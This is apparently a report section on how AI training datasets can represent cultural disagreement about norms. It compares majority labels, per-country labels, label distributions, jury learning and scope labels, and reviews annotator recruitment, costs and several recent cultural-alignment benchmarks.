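A universalist holds that some standards apply everywhere, whether or not people accept them. The interests in staying safe, being heard and not counting for less because of one's sex aren't specific to one culture. The company's norm allows men a form of protest that it denies to women, and women have no good reason to accept it. Universalists can accept norms that differ from American ones, such as a rule that everyone should stay calm at work or that complaints belong in private, as long as the rule applies equally and complaints get an answer.

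The usual worry about universalism is that people mistake their own habits for universal principles. Someone from a blunt workplace might see a private complaint as submission when both parties see it as respect. Broad principles also leave much undecided, since "treat people with respect" doesn't settle whether to contradict them in public. Jiang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They acknowledged that not everyone accepts the declaration but used it anyway, noting that no standard can include every view. The declaration's ban on slavery, for example, excludes the views of people who support slavery.

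Pluralists hold that there are several genuine values, including harmony, candour, loyalty and equality, and that no single formula ranks them. Different societies can therefore balance them differently without any of them being mistaken. One office might have juniors raise objections in meetings, which gains openness, while another has them do so privately afterwards, which protects people's standing. But a rule that juniors may never object gives up candour and safety for a harmony that the second office achieves without silencing anyone. Pluralists can therefore reject that rule and still respect many local customs.

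Its weakness is that someone has to decide which balances are reasonable, and they may just approve of the familiar ones. A practical check is to ask the people a norm restricts separately from those who benefit from it. Suppose the company has 70 men and 30 women, and 70% of the men but only 20% of the women think women should hide their anger. Then 55 of the 100 people support the norm, enough for a majority label, even though 80% of the women reject it.

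## What could replace a single majority label?

A researcher could replace a single majority label with one label per group. If they surveyed that company and stored the women's answers separately from the men's, anyone using the data could see that most of the women reject the norm. A researcher could also recruit a more balanced or more local annotator pool, keep the full label distribution, let a developer choose whose votes count, or record where a norm applies.

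The table applies these alternatives to the invented item about telling your manager in a meeting that the plan is wrong. Groups A and B are now two countries, where 70% and 20% of people, respectively, call this inappropriate. A user asks an assistant whether to do it, without mentioning a country.

| Method | What the dataset would store | What the assistant might say |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, 90 annotators from A and 10 from B | "Inappropriate" | "No, that would be inappropriate." |
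| Majority label, 50 annotators from each country | "Appropriate" | "Yes, that's fine." |
| Label distribution from the balanced pool | 45% inappropriate, 55% appropriate | "People are almost evenly divided, so your manager might take it badly." |
| One label per country | A: inappropriate; B: appropriate | "It depends on the country. Where do you work?" |
| Jury chosen by the developer | Every annotator's answer and profile | "Yes" if each country has six of the 12 seats, "no" if A has nine |
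| Scope of the norm | "Inappropriate in A"; "Warn people of danger: applies everywhere" | "If someone could get hurt, speak up now. Otherwise, where do you work?" |

Balancing the annotator pool reverses the assistant's advice, but the assistant sounds just as certain and the advice still doesn't suit one of the countries. Only the per-country labels and the scope record give the assistant a reason to ask where the user works. The annotators judged only one act, so none of the records shows whether a private conversation would be acceptable in both countries.

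### Recruiting a broader or more local pool

Recruiting in many countries is expensive. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) hired five people for each of 12 countries to judge short conversations with AI systems. Pay ranged from $5 an hour for India to $15 for Germany and Canada. The 1,860 judgments cost $3,022.50, or about $1.63 each, and two pilot rounds cost another $2,362.50. At $1.63 a judgment, five annotators from each of 12 countries cost about $98 per item, compared with $8 for five annotators from a single pool. One-sentence etiquette questions would be quicker to judge and so cheaper, but using 12 countries would still cost about 12 times as much as using a single pool.

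Five people are also too few to establish a country's view on a contested question. If 60% of the country holds a view, it takes about 41 annotators for their majority to match that view 90% of the time. Using that many in each of 12 countries would cost about $800 per item.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), an example of broad recruitment, contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Each rating links to a profile of the rater, so other researchers can regroup the ratings by country or age. But as Saakyan and colleagues point out, participants rated replies in their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to study what Britons tend to prefer, but not to compare how Britons and Americans judge a particular reply.

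For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), locally recruited teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote questions based on their own laws, religions and manners, instead of translating questions written elsewhere. Each of the 6,448 prompts, a count that includes translations, combines a short text with a picture. One pairs "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Giving someone a clock is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. A reply that recommends the clock is therefore safe but culturally inappropriate, and annotators recorded safety and appropriateness separately.

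Separating safety from cultural appropriateness matters because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Parrish and colleagues built an AI judge that rated none of one model's English replies for Pakistan as unsafe, but 41% as culturally inappropriate.

But local pools have majorities too. Three annotators judged each reply, and Parrish and colleagues took the majority's answer. For India, the four people who rated Hindi replies and the four who rated Tamil replies were all Hindu, so we can't tell from their ratings how Muslims who speak those languages would have judged the replies. The Singapore pool had Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese group, although most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese. Nine of the project's own researchers, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean-language replies. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that labels from such pools reflect the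 biases of the subgroups that supplied them.

Workers hired to represent a country may also have little recent experience of it. Ayad and colleagues recruited people "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with each country, which could include someone of Egyptian descent who has never worked in Egypt. Saakyan and colleagues warn that workers with more than one nationality may report whichever earns the highest wages, which is another reason to use birthplace or longest residence instead. For workplace norms, it would be more useful to ask where and when annotators have worked, because someone who grew up in Lagos but has spent their whole career in London may know Nigerian family life well without knowing much about Nigerian offices.

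### Keeping the disagreement

If several people have already judged each item, researchers can store the label distribution at almost no extra cost by keeping all the answers. A precise distribution is more expensive because it requires more annotators. With ten annotators from an evenly divided population, the recorded share for each label will typically be about 16 percentage points too high or too low.

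A distribution over "appropriate" and "inappropriate" also gives no information about other ways of acting. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose among five replies that made the same point in different styles. The 48 conversations cover different situations, such as giving critical feedback, and different relationships, such as boss and employee. OpenAI's model o3 wrote the scenarios and replies, and the researchers checked all of them. The 24 annotators came from the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria, three from each country.

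Instead of a majority label, Havaldar and colleagues stored a range of acceptable styles for each country. They numbered the replies 1 to 5 and calculated

accepted range = mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If answers followed a bell curve, this range would cover the middle half of them. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country could use the ranges to look for a reply acceptable in all eight countries. The ranges also depend on the relationship. In India, for example, expressing gratitude was more common at work than within the family, so a single "Indian" setting for politeness would be wrong in one of those contexts.

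Three annotators are too few for the formula to work well. If two choose reply 1 and the third chooses reply 5, the range after rounding runs from 1 to 4. It includes replies 2, 3 and 4, which nobody chose, and leaves out the third annotator's choice.

Havaldar and colleagues then asked five AI models to pick the best reply for each country. The models' choices fell within the accepted range 64% of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, and 49% for India. The researchers conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. But their example range, 1.25 to 2.67, makes replies 1, 2 and 3 all correct, so random guessing would succeed 60% of the time. Unless most of the ranges are narrower, the models may barely have beaten chance. The range also widens when a country's annotators disagree more, which makes the test easier.

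Ayad and colleagues' study shows how labels differ when each country has its own. Their annotators judged whether an AI system had shown behaviours such as flattery of delusions, political bias or stereotyping. Of 11 questions about what counts as these behaviours, only one got the same majority answer in all 12 countries, and four got opposite answers in different countries. Annotators for Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were the strictest about stereotyping.

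These differences are hard to interpret. Ayad and colleagues adapted the conversations to each country, so annotators in different countries were judging different texts. Annotators from the same country also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 overall, from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. Small samples can also create differences between identical populations. If 60% of people in every country would answer yes, and five people voted in each, the majority answer would be the same in all 12 countries only about 1% of the time.

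A researcher can reduce this problem by storing the number of votes alongside each country's label. Developers would then see "France: yes, 3 of 5" instead of "France: yes", and would know to be cautious.

### Letting a developer choose the jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. They instead train a model to predict how each annotator would rate an unrated item. The model works much like a film recommendation system, using the item's text and the annotator's demographic groups and past ratings.

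The developer then specifies who should have each seat on a jury, usually of 12. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median jury's verdict, how often other juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. For the item about the manager, the median jury would approve if each country had six seats, and would object if three of B's seats went to A.

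Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A model that used only the text was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting an individual annotator's rating. Adding information about the annotator's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the annotator's history reduced it to 0.61. The text-only model was much less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the full model was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

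In the same study, moderators of online communities designed juries. In the 16 juries analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore affects verdicts, but the study could not show that the new ones were better, because there was no independent standard to judge them by.

Jury learning can reuse an old dataset, which is much cheaper than hiring new annotators, but only if the dataset includes each annotator's answers and profile. It also can't represent people who never took part. A developer who wanted Japanese nurses to judge an incident on a ward would still have to recruit some. And a developer who dislikes a verdict can keep changing the jury until it gives a different one, so outsiders need to know who was on the jury and why.

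### Marking where a norm applies

A scope label records whether a norm applies to everyone or only within a particular culture. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,348 culture-specific norms from 49 countries and 975 universal ones. For example, the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice is culture-specific, because doing so resembles a funeral ritual in China, while the ban on torture is universal.

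About 46% of the norms labelled universal came from two datasets whose annotators were mostly North American or British (156 from Social Chemistry 101 and 290 from ETHICS). Three reviewers with varied cultural backgrounds checked each universal norm, and at least two had to accept the label. But they saw the proposed label first and only had to agree or disagree, which makes agreement easier. In a smaller check, two people labelled 100 norms without seeing a proposed label and agreed well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

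The reviewers' votes eliminated 23.5% of the candidate norms. Many of the discarded norms concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious food rules, where a local custom expresses a widely shared value. Many norms about workplace conflict are similar, such as the one against humiliating a colleague. A dataset could keep such cases by storing two entries: "don't humiliate colleagues", marked as universal, and "public correction humiliates people", with a list of places where it is true.

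Liang and colleagues then tested 21 models. When classifying norms, the models labelled at most 7.6% of the culture-specific ones as universal. They more often labelled universal norms as culture-specific, as GPT-4.1 did with 70% of them. Classifying well did not predict how a model would respond to false statements about norms. Six models classified at least 97% of norms correctly but accepted or made worse 40% to 42% of the false statements.

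Most of those failures involved statements that presented a universal norm as one culture's own, or that credited a custom to the wrong country. Some may not be very harmful. For example, a model could reasonably accept the statement that Koreans consider it wrong to betray a friend, even though people elsewhere agree. The models were much better at rejecting statements that imposed a local custom on everyone, failing on only 2% to 17% of them. Imposing a local custom on everyone is the error this scope label would most need to prevent in workplace advice.

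### Changing the options and the guidance

Better recruitment doesn't help if annotators never see the answer they would prefer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, including some replies that the researchers had selected to express different values. People varied widely within every country, but the English replies from the 21 models the researchers tested nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, matching only 41% of participants.

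The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, about 14 of which concerned these values, so a person's score on either value dimension rests on roughly seven choices. The models' scores cover all the relevant requests. Some of the variation among people is therefore due to chance, but chance can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

Developers usually collect preferences by having a model write several replies and asking people to choose. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one expressing traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same replies in more than 2,500 cases, so researchers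 can study disagreement in a way that PRISM doesn't allow. For the question about the manager, the method might add a reply suggesting that a senior colleague raise the problem. Without such a reply, annotators who would prefer it have to choose something else, and the data will misrepresent their preferences.

Companies can also ask the public about the written guidance that shapes a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a continuing investment.

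This method is an inexpensive way to find objections to a general principle, but it is poorly suited to settling local etiquette. If 1,000 people were drawn equally from 20 countries, there would be only 50 from each, and an estimate of opinion in one country could easily be wrong by 14 points. People who agree that a model should be honest and caring may also disagree about what it should tell an employee to say in a meeting.

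### AI models as annotators

Replacing human annotators with AI models would remove most of the cost of covering many countries. Saakyan and colleagues had four small models predict whether most people in each of the study's four cultural quadrants would call an item unsafe. On ratings that Davani and colleagues collected from 21 countries, the models did not reliably beat a program that always answers "unsafe". Larger models might do better, but those that Ayad and colleagues tried as judges also understated the differences between countries. The model they chose, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the country's majority answer 67.7% of the time. But when five annotators barely agree, a mismatch with their majority is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

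Models may be more useful for deciding which items need more human annotators. Saakyan and colleagues trained a model to tell comments that only one quadrant found unsafe from comments that every quadrant found safe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are correct with the share of relevant comments the model finds, was 0.72 out of 1. That is only slightly better than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every comment, since the test had equal numbers of each kind.

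Even a moderately accurate filter can save money. Suppose a model finds 72% of the culturally sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the others, which would give an F1 score of about 0.72 on an evenly mixed test. If 10% of items are sensitive, it will flag about a third of the dataset. A researcher could then pay annotators from many countries to label only that third, which would still include 72% of the sensitive items.

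The remaining 28% would keep misleading labels unless people also checked a random sample of unflagged items. On models that rarely broke the rules, for example, the AI judge for Pluralis missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human annotators had found. Parrish and colleagues therefore recommend it only for triage and analysis, but even triage is risky if nobody checks what the judge lets through.

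### Advising a user without stereotyping them

Country labels can lead an assistant to stereotype users who differ from their country's majority, such as the three in ten people in country A who accept open disagreement with a manager. Guessing the country from a user's name or language makes this worse, because someone from A may work in B. The assistant should ask where the user works and what colleagues usually do, and treat any country figure as a starting point. It could say, "Many managers there would prefer to hear this in private, but you know yours better than I do," which uses the data without assuming that this manager fits it.

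Some users won't want to answer. The assistant can then suggest something likely to be acceptable in most places, such as asking in the meeting whether the team could go over the plan's risks. Developers would need to test assistants with and without a named country. In Ayad and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenario named no country, and an average of 2.72 when it named one. Each condition had only nine conversations and the topics changed with the country, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

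Adapting to local norms can also help preserve unfair ones. None of the methods prevents this automatically, and a local pool or per-country label could make it worse by presenting a dominant group's preference as the country's culture. Researchers can reduce the risk by storing separate labels from the people a norm restricts. In the company where most men think women should hide their anger, the assistant could tell a woman that many male colleagues may react badly and that most of the women reject the rule. It could then help her raise her safety warnings effectively, without telling her she is wrong to be angry.
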